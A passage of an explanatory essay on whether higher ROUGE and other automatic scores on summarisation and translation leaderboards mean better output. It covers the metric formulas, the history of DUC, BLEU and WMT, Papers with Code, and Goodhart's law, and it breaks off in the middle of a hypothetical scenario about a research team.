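# Summarisation leaderboards: do higher scores mean better summaries?

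## What is a summarisation leaderboard and how is its score computed?

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main information. A summarisation leaderboard is a public table that ranks summarisation systems by their score on a shared set of documents. The score is usually ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE counts the words that a system's summary shares with a summary written by a person. When researchers call a system "state of the art", they generally mean it has the best score in such a table.

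*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of summarisation method. Extractive methods assemble a summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences, while abstractive methods may write words and phrases the source does not contain. Extraction is easier, because a copied sentence is nearly always grammatical and seldom wrong, but it rules out paraphrase and generalisation, which people rely on when they summarise. The distinction is less clear in practice. The paper's own system is abstractive, yet it copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the human-written summaries in the same dataset. It could also produce new wording, as when it summarised a report of Wayne Rooney scoring in a 3-1 win over Aston Villa by writing that Manchester United "beat" Villa, a verb that was not in the report.

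### The documents and the reference summaries

A ranking makes sense only if every system summarises the same documents. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts: a training set that the system learns from, a validation set that its developers use to compare settings, and a test set that they keep back for the final score. Each test document comes with a human-written reference summary, and a scoring program compares the system's output with it.

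Most summarisation rankings have used CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories originally collected to produce reading-comprehension questions. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail* website. Both sites listed the highlights of their articles in a few bullet points, and the team turned each bullet point into a fill-in-the-blank question by deleting a name. A year later, Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues adapted the dataset for summarisation, using each article's bullet points as its reference summary.

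In the version that See and colleagues used, the average article has 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and the average reference summary has 56, in three or four sentences. There are 287,226 pairs of article and summary for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Hermann and colleagues took all their test articles from April 2015, 1,093 from CNN and 10,397 from the *Daily Mail*, which add up to exactly the 11,490 in the summarisation test set. A high rank on CNN/DailyMail therefore means, strictly, success at reproducing the highlights that two news websites published in a single month, about nine in ten of them from the *Daily Mail*.

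### From shared words to a score

ROUGE-N compares two texts by their n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. Let *s* be the system's summary and *r* the reference summary. The first step is to count the matches:

$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(c_s(g),\, c_r(g)\big)$$

The sum runs over all n-grams *g*, and $c_s(g)$ and $c_r(g)$ are the number of times *g* occurs in *s* and in *r*. Taking the smaller count stops a system from gaining extra matches by repetition. If the reference contains "storm" once, a summary that contains it ten times still gets one match.

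Precision is the share of the system's n-grams that match, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Writing $|s|_n$ and $|r|_n$ for the number of n-grams in each text (a text of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 of them), the formulas are:

$$P_n = \frac{M_n}{|s|_n} \qquad R_n = \frac{M_n}{|r|_n} \qquad F1_n = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n} = \frac{2M_n}{|s|_n+|r|_n}$$

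Mu and Lim (2022) give the compact form on the right in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*. F1 combines precision and recall because a system could raise its recall by writing a very long summary, or its precision by writing only a few safe words. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, uses F1 for this reason, and leaderboards now usually report F1 multiplied by 100.

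ROUGE-L replaces the n-grams with the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, and $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words, then:

$$P_L = \frac{L}{|s|} \qquad R_L = \frac{L}{|r|} \qquad F1_L = \frac{2L}{|s|+|r|}$$

Scoring programs also have settings, such as whether to strip word endings before matching, that move the numbers.

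Suppose the reference summary is "the storm closed the airport on monday" and a system writes "the storm opened the airport on monday", which is false. Each sentence has seven words and six pairs of adjacent words. Six words match ("the" twice, "storm", "airport", "on" and "monday"), so precision and recall are both 6/7 and ROUGE-1 is 85.7. Four pairs match ("the storm", "the airport", "airport on" and "on monday"), so ROUGE-2 is 4/6, or 66.7. The longest common subsequence is "the storm the airport on monday", which has six words, so ROUGE-L is also 85.7.

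Another system produces "flights were halted monday by bad weather". This is a fair paraphrase, also seven words long, but it shares only the word "monday" with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are 1/7, or 14.3, and its ROUGE-2 score is 0. The table adds three more candidates for the same reference.

| Candidate summary | Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the storm opened the airport on monday | false | 85.7 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
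| the storm shut the airport on monday | true | 85.7 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| the storm closed the airport | true, leaves out the day | 83.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| flights were halted monday by bad weather | fair paraphrase | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| monday on airport the closed storm the | unreadable | 100 | 0 | 42.9 |

The first two rows have identical scores, even though "opened" reverses the meaning of the reference and "shut" preserves it, because each counts only as a word that the reference lacks. The third candidate has perfect precision, since all five of its words are in the reference, but its recall is 5/7, so its ROUGE-1 is lower than that of the false sentence with "opened". The last row is the reference written backwards. Its ROUGE-1 is perfect because matching single words doesn't depend on word order, but its ROUGE-2 is zero.

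One sentence is a harsh test, though, because a leaderboard score is the mean over the whole test set, and the case for ROUGE rests on that mean. Over 11,490 articles, a system that regularly picks the content the editors picked should share more words with them than a system that does not, whatever happens in a particular sentence. This holds if chance differences in wording affect all the systems equally. If one system paraphrases or invents more than its rivals, the error is in the same direction in article after article, and averaging does not remove it.

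### How a system gets its row

NLP-progress, a website that volunteers maintain, publishes tables of this kind on its *Summarization* page. The rows below come from its separate tables for extractive and abstractive systems on CNN/DailyMail. MatchSum is extractive, meaning that it selects sentences from the article. BART, PEGASUS and BRIO are abstractive neural networks, which write their own sentences.

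| System | Year | Type | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 2022 | abstractive | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |
| MatchSum | 2020 | extractive | 44.41 | 20.86 | 40.55 |
| PEGASUS | 2019 | abstractive | 44.17 | 21.47 | 41.11 |
| BART | 2019 | abstractive | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| Lead-3 | 2017 | baseline | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 2017 | abstractive | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |

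The ranking depends on the column used, with MatchSum second by ROUGE-1 and fourth by ROUGE-2. Some of the gaps are also tiny. If a summary and its reference both have 56 words, one point of ROUGE-1 is a little over half a shared word. BRIO's lead over BART is then about two shared words per summary, and the 0.01-point gap between PEGASUS and BART is one extra shared word in roughly 180 summaries. See and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of up to 0.25 points either way for their own scores on the same test set, so a difference of 0.01 is no reason to prefer one system.

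Lead-3, a baseline that simply returns the first three sentences of the article, beat See and colleagues' best model, the pointer-generator, on all three scores. They suggest two reasons. News writers put the most important information at the top, so the opening of an article is already a kind of summary. The choice of highlights is also subjective. There are many equally good ways to pick three or four points from an article of 39 sentences, and a system that departs from the obvious choice, or from the original phrasing, is more likely to miss the reference than to match it. Exact word matching is probably not the whole cause, because Lead-3 still scored higher, by 22.2 to 18.7, on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word.

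The baseline's strength depends on the dataset. NLP-progress has another table for XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Lead-3 has a ROUGE-1 of only 16.30 there, partly because three sentences are far too long for the task, while BRIO has 49.07. A ROUGE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and how well the simplest method does on it. Scores can also differ between versions of one dataset, and NLP-progress has separate tables for two versions of CNN/DailyMail. Lead-3 has 39.2 on the earlier version, which replaces the names of people and places with markers, and 40.34 on the later one.

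Rows in these tables are usually copied from papers. Under the contributor guidelines in NLP-progress' *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, anyone can propose a new row by editing a text file, the best result should stay on top, and results from published papers are preferred. Papers with Code, a larger site that covered many areas of machine learning, also drew on papers. Annotators labelled each result in a paper with its task, dataset, metric and score, using an interface described in *AxCell* (2020). *AxCell* is a program meant to automate that work. On one test of extracting complete results, it reached an F1 of 25.8 out of 100, against 7.5 for its predecessor. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. In May 2026, a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, revived it. AI now adds evaluation results to the papers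 that users submit, according to Niels (2026) in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

When a leaderboard copies a score from a paper, the system's developers ran the system and chose the scoring software, and whoever adds the row doesn't have to read any of the summaries. Relying on developers' own scores can affect the ranking. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected the outputs of 23 summarisation models on CNN/DailyMail from their developers and scored them all with the same tools. On NLP-progress, the model T5 has a ROUGE-1 of 43.52 and ranks below BART and PEGASUS. In SummEval's scoring, T5 has 44.79 and ranks above both, while their scores barely change. The difference may come from the software or from a different variant of T5, but a reader of the leaderboard can't tell which.

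### What people mean by a good summary

Fabbri and colleagues also had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which are a convenient guide to what readers want. Relevance means that the summary selects the important content, without padding or redundancy. Factual consistency (which they call "consistency") means that the source supports every statement in the summary. Coherence means that the sentences build on one another instead of just listing related information. Fluency means that each sentence is grammatical and free of formatting faults. Usefulness for a task, such as deciding whether to read the full article, could be a fifth. Leaderboards rarely have a column for usefulness, but NLP-progress has one in its table for web-search snippets, where the only system listed scores 66.18 for usefulness and 25.7 for ROUGE-1.

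ROUGE measures relevance best, but only indirectly. If the system and the editor chose the same facts, they probably used some of the same words. But the editor could have chosen other facts or worded them differently. See and colleagues give the example of a CNN story about people-smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. The reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, but its ROUGE score is 0.

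Factual consistency poses a more basic difficulty, because the formulas compare the output only with the reference and never use the source document. An invented detail lowers the score when it replaces a word in the reference, but so does a true detail that the editor left out of the reference. One of the weaker systems that See and colleagues tested summarised an article in which Nigeria's newly elected president expressed confidence that his government could "thwart criminals". The system's summary said that his government would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". A reader would reject the summary for that phrase alone, but ROUGE counts it only as a few unmatched words.

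ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L partly reflect fluency, since scrambling words breaks up pairs and sequences, as the backwards sentence showed. However, well-formed sentences that differ from the reference lose the same pairs, so a low ROUGE-2 does not distinguish bad grammar from fresh wording. Coherence affects the scores less. Putting a summary's sentences in the wrong order does not change ROUGE-1 at all, and it changes ROUGE-2 only at the joins between sentences. Usefulness depends on what a reader is trying to do, which cannot be determined from the summary or the reference. A warning above the tables on NLP-progress states that ROUGE and similar metrics assess only the selection of content, mostly by shared words, so claiming the state of the art from these metrics alone is "questionable".

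ROUGE is still useful to the extent that word overlap and summary quality tend to go together, but that link can weaken once people work to raise the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A leaderboard makes ROUGE a target by design. Between 2017 and 2022, the best ROUGE-1 score among the abstractive systems on NLP-progress' main CNN/DailyMail table rose from 39.53 to 47.78. ROUGE-1 directly measures only word overlap, so this rise doesn't by itself show whether the summaries improved.

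## How did automatic scores come to steer text generation?

Shared test sets for summarisation are older than ROUGE, and at first people did the scoring. The practice grew out of evaluations that the US government paid for. An agency would set a task, send every research group the same documents, and judge all the systems' output together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had done this for document search since the early 1990s, in the yearly Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). TREC was 11 years old and had 93 participants when *The Development and Evolution of TREC and DUC* (Harman, 2002) described its history.

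Summarisation had its first large contest of this kind in 1998. SUMMAC, part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, compared 16 systems, according to *DUC in context*, a 2007 review. In some of its tests, people read a summary in place of a document and decided whether the document was relevant to a search. This is extrinsic evaluation, which measures how much a summary helps with a task, whereas intrinsic evaluation judges the summary itself. In 2000 a group of researchers wrote a roadmap for a new series of contests that would begin with intrinsic evaluation and phase in extrinsic evaluation over time, but extrinsic evaluation never became the norm. A 2015 survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) found that about 75% of published text-generation systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, and that the share was growing.

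### Scoring by hand at DUC

NIST launched the new series, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), in 2001 with DARPA's sponsorship (Harman and Over, 2002, *The DUC Summarization Evaluations*). Participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen over the first six years.

DUC's main measure was coverage, which Nenkova (2005) explains in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*. A person wrote a model summary, which the organisers split into clauses. An assessor then scored how much of each clause's information the system's summary expressed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Coverage was the average of these scores. Because the assessor compared meanings, a paraphrase could earn full credit. But the comparison was still with one person's choice of content, and coverage did not include readability, which was judged in separate questions.

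In 2002, DUC asked for 100-word summaries of single news articles, and the baseline was the article's first 100 words. The baseline's coverage was 0.37 and the best system's was 0.39, which was not a statistically significant difference. The people who wrote summaries for comparison averaged between 0.46 and 0.57, and most of them were significantly better than the baseline. Systems had room to improve, but none had managed to in either of the two years. DUC then dropped the task. *DUC in context* explains that summarising single articles had turned out "much less interesting than expected", because simple baselines did so well, but Nenkova concluded from the same figures that the problem remained open.

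DUC used new documents every year, which kept developers from tuning their systems to the test but made progress hard to measure. The best system's coverage on 100-word summaries of several articles about one topic rose from 0.24 in 2002 to 0.30 in 2004. Nenkova would not call this an improvement, because the 2004 articles might have been easier to summarise.

### BLEU and ROUGE

The bigger problem was the time human judging took. Lin (2004) wrote in *ROUGE* that judging summaries on DUC's scale, even on a few simple questions, would take over 3,000 hours of work. A group could enter a contest once a year, but it could not have people judge its summaries after every small change to its system.

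Researchers in machine translation had the same problem, and IBM had a solution. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues published BLEU, a score based on the idea that a good machine translation resembles a professional human one. BLEU measures precision: the share of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in at least one of several human translations. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are those four shares over the whole test set, $c$ is the length of the system's output and $r$ is the length of the closest references, then:

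$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4} \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

*BP* is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of output that is shorter than the references.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculate the BLEU score of a clumsy sentence about a prisoner on his way to Miami. When the sentence is compared with four reference translations, 15 of its 18 tokens match, as do 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-token sequences. The geometric mean of these proportions is 0.42. This is also the BLEU score, because the closest reference has 18 tokens too and there is therefore no brevity penalty.

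Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU's scores for five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judgments, and NIST's yearly translation contests kept checking the metric against manual evaluation. Scoring that once took weeks of reading now took seconds. In 2003, about a year after BLEU was published, Franz Och introduced minimum error rate training, which adjusts a translation system's internal weights to get the best possible score on a development set. That score was usually BLEU, so developers were now optimising their systems for the same metric they used to evaluate them.

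Lin's ROUGE applied the same idea to summarisation, but divided the matches by the length of the reference instead of the length of the system's output, as BLEU does. This made ROUGE a measure of recall, which suited DUC's question of how much of the model summary a system had covered. When there were several references, a summary's score came from the one it matched best.

Lin tested ROUGE on three years of DUC results. He averaged each system's ROUGE scores and human coverage scores, then correlated the two across systems. For single-article summaries in 2002, nearly all the ROUGE variants he tried had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across 14 systems. The 2001 correlations were lower, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Correlations were weaker and less stable for summaries of several articles, with ROUGE-L between 0.49 and 0.65 on the 100-word tasks. Lin described achieving high correlation on such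 summaries as an open research topic.

These were good reasons to use ROUGE at DUC, but it was later used for more than they justified. The human scores were themselves comparisons with a reference summary, so the correlations show that ROUGE could stand in for an assessor making that comparison, but not that it could detect false statements or poor writing. Two very weak entries probably also helped raise the 2002 correlation. Nenkova's table gives them coverage of 0.06 and 0.08, while the other 12 systems lie between 0.29 and 0.39. Any metric that scores those two far below the rest will have a high correlation, even if it is unreliable among the other 12.

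At DUC the limits mattered less, because NIST continued to pay assessors. In *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, Dang (2007) thanked ten of them, along with 32 teams from 11 countries. In 2008 DUC became the summarisation track of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), according to NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences* page. As at DUC, assessors rated content and readability, and NIST published ROUGE scores beside their ratings, so a team could see in the same document whether people agreed with its ROUGE score. From 2009 TAC also ran a contest between metrics, in which entrants tried to predict the assessors' scores.

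### Early objections

The first serious criticism of using automatic scores to steer text generation came from machine translation, where Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

To argue that it is not sufficient, they count the ways a translation's words can be reordered without lowering its score. BLEU checks word order only within short runs, so if a sentence is split wherever a word pair fails to match, shuffling the pieces loses no matches. A translation with *k* words and *b* matching pairs has at least (*k* − *b*)! such orderings. The sentence about the prisoner has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm" and has the same BLEU score as the original. For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number was above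 10<sup>73</sup>. No real system shuffles its output at random, so the count shows only how loosely a given score constrains word order.

In NIST's 2005 contest for Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth out of seven by BLEU. It translated one sentence as saying that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". The judges gave this sentence 4s and 5s out of 5, and gave 2s and 3s to a rival's muddled version that had a similar number of matches. Across all seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in how much meaning the judges found in the translations ($R^2 = 0.14$), and almost none of the variation in fluency ($R^2 = 0.002$).

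However, the misranked entry was unusual, because English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. The other six systems were fully automatic, of the same type and trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to BLEU. Among those six, the $R^2$ between BLEU and human ratings was 0.87 for meaning and 0.74 for fluency. BLEU was therefore useful for comparing similar systems but unreliable for comparing systems built differently.

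To test BLEU, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial translator based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They deliberately weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. A research group that relied on BLEU would have had little reason to work on a rule-based system. They recommended using BLEU more selectively, with small, focused manual evaluations where it was unsuitable.

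Translation researchers did keep human judges. In the same year, Koehn helped organise a contest between 14 teams on six European language pairs. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, scored the entries by BLEU and also had people rate their fluency and adequacy (how much of the source content they kept). The contest became the yearly WMT evaluation, which still bases its official ranking on human judgment.

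Anja Belz and Ehud Reiter raised a related objection about data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data into prose. In a 2006 paper, they compared several systems that wrote weather forecasts, one based on expert knowledge and the others statistical. Forecasting experts and non-experts rated the texts. Of the metrics they tried, NIST's variant of BLEU, which gives more weight to rare word sequences, correlated best with the human ratings, at above 0.8. But every metric favoured systems that chose the most frequent wording. They concluded that automatic scores had considerable potential, but that researchers should back them with human evaluation, or at least with evidence that the metric works in the domain.

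Their later work was less encouraging. In a 2009 study, they found weak evidence that such metrics track the quality of the language and no evidence that they track the quality of the content, as Gehrmann and colleagues recount. Belz and Albert Gatt had studied systems that describe an object so that a listener can pick it out. They concluded that a system's skill at producing human-like descriptions "may be completely unrelated to its effect on human task-performance". In 2018 Reiter reviewed published comparisons of BLEU with human judgment. He found BLEU useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but did not recommend it for other tasks or for judging individual texts.

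The E2E challenge of 2017 tested data-to-text systems on a larger scale. Ondřej Dušek, Jekaterina Novikova and Verena Rieser published about 50,000 short restaurant descriptions, each paired with the facts it should express, such as the restaurant's name, cuisine and price range. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. Most were neural networks that learned directly from the examples, and these generally had the highest word-overlap scores. But the simpler networks often left out or changed facts, and human judges preferred some hand-built systems for overall quality. The winner was also a neural network, but its developers had added checks on the facts.

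In a 2015 image captioning contest on COCO, a large collection of photographs, systems outscored people on automatic metrics. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, whose Google system shared first place, later published a comparison with human captions that the contest's server had also scored. Google's system scored 0.943 on CIDEr, a word-overlap metric designed for captions, and 0.309 on BLEU, while the human captions scored 0.854 and 0.217. But human judges rated Google's captions as good as or better than a person's only 27% of the time, compared with 64% for other people's captions. The systems probably scored higher because they gain from always using the most common phrasing, as Belz and Reiter had seen with weather forecasts, whereas people describe the same photograph in many different ways.

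Researchers kept using the metrics despite these objections. Critics could show that a score was misleading in a particular case, but the remedy was usually more human evaluation, which researchers had adopted the scores to avoid.

### From DUC to CNN/DailyMail

By the mid-2010s, summarisation researchers were turning to neural networks that write their own sentences. These networks need a great many examples to learn from. DUC had only hundreds, because it had people write its summaries specially. Its 2002 single-article task, for example, used 295 documents. News websites had already written summaries of a sort for hundreds of thousands of articles. When Nallapati and colleagues adapted CNN/DailyMail for summarisation in 2016, researchers gained nearly 300,000 training examples at almost no cost.

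| | DUC single-article task, 2002 | CNN/DailyMail, since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Test documents | 295, new each year | 11,490, always the same |
| References per document | 2 | 1 |
| Writers of the references | people working for the evaluation | website editors |
| Length of a summary | about 100 words | up to the system |
| Main score | human coverage | ROUGE F1 |

The fixed test set solved Nenkova's problem, since a score from 2022 is directly comparable with one from 2017. But developers could also see how earlier systems had done on the same articles and build on whatever had raised the score. Lin had found that correlations with human judgment improved with more references, and CNN/DailyMail has only one per article. A downloadable dataset also comes with no budget for human assessors, so teams that wanted human ratings now had to arrange and pay for their own.

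The change also brought back a task that DUC had abandoned because systems struggled to beat a baseline that copied the opening of the article. Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, is much the same baseline, and fifteen years later it still scored higher than See and colleagues' pointer-generator.

DUC fixed the length of summaries, which made ROUGE recall a fair comparison, because a system that added one sentence had to drop another. Even ROUGE-L, which Lin defined as a balance of precision and recall, counted only recall in the DUC settings. Early neural work also cut every output at a set length, such as 75 bytes for headlines.

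On CNN/DailyMail, systems choose the length of their summaries, and recall favours longer ones. Suppose the reference has 56 words. One system writes 56 words, of which 22 match, and another writes 112, of which 30 match. The longer summary has higher recall (53.6 against 39.3), but the shorter one has higher F1, which also counts precision (39.3 against 35.7). Nallapati and colleagues therefore reported F1 on the full output, and other researchers followed. This removed the reward for length alone, but it also let developers adjust length to raise the score, which a fixed limit had prevented.

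Scores then climbed quickly. Nallapati and colleagues had scored 35.46 on ROUGE-1, using the version of the dataset that hides names. In 2018, a system called Bottom-Up, which first picks out the words worth copying from the article, passed Lead-3 with 41.22 on the version with names. The largest change in method came in 2019, when BART and PEGASUS added about three points. Their developers trained them first on huge amounts of ordinary text and then on summaries. BRIO, whose developers trained it to prefer candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores, added more than three further points in March 2022.

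Scores mostly stopped rising after that. CodeSOTA's *CNN/DailyMail Summarization*, a page on a newer leaderboard site, marks the benchmark as saturated, with no significant improvement since 2022, and says that evaluation has moved to model judges, human preferences and checks of factual consistency. "Saturated" here means that the top score has stopped rising, not that summaries can't get better.

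### The rise and fall of Papers with Code

In 2017, a researcher who wanted to know the best score on CNN/DailyMail had to search through recent papers. Papers with Code, which launched in 2018, let researchers find such scores in seconds. The site linked papers to their code and ranked results in a table for each combination of task, dataset and metric. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) compares it to a Wikipedia of machine-learning research.

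The site made existing scores much easier to find and cite, but no more informative. DUC's reports had shown ROUGE scores beside human ratings of the same summaries. ROUGE scores fit easily into a table organised by metric because every paper reports them. Human ratings are hard to fit because their questions, judges and scales differ from paper to paper. Most readers therefore saw ROUGE scores without human ratings beside them.

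Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, closed the site around 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. CodeSOTA has an interest in the story because it presents itself as a successor, but HyperAI's *Paper With Code Shuts Down* describes the same end. Since early July, dataset titles had been garbled and pages had failed to load, and the team had left users' questions unanswered. The web address then began to redirect to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page that shows what researchers are reading and has no leaderboards. An archive of the old data survives on GitHub. The closure showed how much the field, which had relied on the site to define the state of the art, depended on one company's willingness to maintain it.

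Niels did most of the work on the revival in May 2026. At the launch, he wrote that AI agents were building the leaderboards from papers and that he was checking the results himself for the time being. A week later the site had about 3,000 results, and Niels had added support for multiple metrics per leaderboard, so a table of speech-recognition systems, for instance, can show speed as well as errors. Automation has removed most of the remaining work of compiling a ranking, but the numbers still come from the developers' papers. CodeSOTA, by contrast, requires teams that submit a score to supply a public model and a script, which it promises to run before publishing the result. This would catch a wrong score, but not a summary that scores well and reads badly.

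### Translation in 2025

Machine translation has gone further than summarisation in replacing word overlap with better metrics, and it has kept its human judges. The 2025 WMT contest therefore allows an unusually clear comparison between metrics and human judgement. It covered 60 systems, 36 of them from participating teams. The organisers published an automatic ranking in August and a human one in November.

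The automatic ranking, AutoRank, no longer used BLEU. For most languages it combined five scores, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Two came from language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged translations using a prompt called GEMBA. The other three came from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers put the five scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result so that the best system scored 1 and the worst scored the total number of systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

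Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. Human judges scored it above every other machine in only one pair, English to Korean, where its lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant. Gemini was in the top group for 14 pairs. In the table, human scores run from 0 to 100 and a lower AutoRank is better.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
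|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training may explain the difference. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several translations and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA with another language model as the judge, both closely related to metrics used in the automatic ranking. Several other systems also fell from the automatic ranking to the human one, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to select their output. This is a correlation across finished systems, though, and nobody trained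 the same model without the metrics for comparison.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best in 10 language pairs among the smaller, openly available systems, which the contest ranks separately. Judges also preferred it to Gemini for Chinese. Training with the metrics was broadly useful, but the scores overstated how much the system had improved.

The automatic ranking failed in a different way for Egyptian Arabic. Among the systems that people judged, the four with the best AutoRank all had human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 with a worse AutoRank of 6.7. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics that are not given the name of the target language would probably miss this. The three annotators agreed almost perfectly on a shared sample, with a correlation of 0.96, so chance is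 not a plausible explanation. The human scores deserve more caution in other languages such as Japanese, where agreement between annotators was only 0.28.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The organisers didn't trust the neural metrics for Bhojpuri, so they used chrF++, which counts shared characters and words much as ROUGE does. This cruder metric placed the system far down the list, and human judges agreed, giving it 1.7 out of 100. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the top system is usable. For Maasai, where the organisers also used chrF++, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first, yet human judges gave it 4.8 and the best machine system 9.8.

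Human judgment still takes a lot of time. WMT's figures for the number of annotations and the time per annotation imply about 2,100 hours of work for 14 of the language pairs, not far from the 3,000 hours that led Lin to look for an alternative. The organisers can't have people judge everything, so they use AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. The rest keep their automatic rank as the official result, so a system that the metrics undervalue may never reach a human judge.

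## How does a leaderboard change what researchers do?

A leaderboard influences research only through the people who consult it, above all the conference reviewers who decide which papers to accept. A reviewer can check a system's rank in a few seconds, but finding out whether it writes better summaries would mean reading dozens of them beside the source articles. Authors seldom make this possible. Gehrmann and colleagues audited 66 text-generation papers from 2021 and found only two whose authors had released their system's output on the test set.

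Several experienced researchers think reviewers rely on rank. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, cite the researcher Anna Rogers for the point that a reviewer may reject a model for falling short of the state of the art. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, writes that reviewers often show little interest in whether a metric is valid or an experiment rigorous, which encourages "quick and dirty" evaluation. In a 2022 essay, Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni named poor reviewing as a root cause of "SOTA-chasing", the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores. These claims are based on the researchers' judgment rather than on counts of actual reviews.

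An author who expects to face such reviewers has reason to plan the whole project around the table. The author can compare a score on CNN/DailyMail directly with those of dozens of earlier systems, while a new dataset has no earlier scores. An idea that might raise ROUGE is also safer to pursue than one whose benefit only a reader would see. A team usually trains many versions of a system and can stop when one of them passes the leader.

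Stopping in this way lets a team rise in the ranking by luck. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions, and chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 ROUGE-1 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.19 points above the mean, which is 19 times the gap between PEGASUS and BART on NLP-progress. A team can avoid this by picking its version on the validation set and using the test set once. But the CNN/DailyMail test set is public, so outsiders can't tell how often a team has used it.

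Some of the problem remains even when teams are careful, because a leaderboard puts the highest of many noisy scores first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines this "winner's curse" in leaderboards for language models. First place depends partly on luck, so the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many test tasks.

### Half a point of ROUGE or half the errors

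A hypothetical team in 2020 has a summariser that scores 44.2 on ROUGE-1. Its rivals, listed on NLP-progress, are MatchSum at 44.41, PEGASUS at 44.17 and BART at 44.16. One in five of the team's summaries contains a factual error, and the team has time for one more project before the conference deadline.

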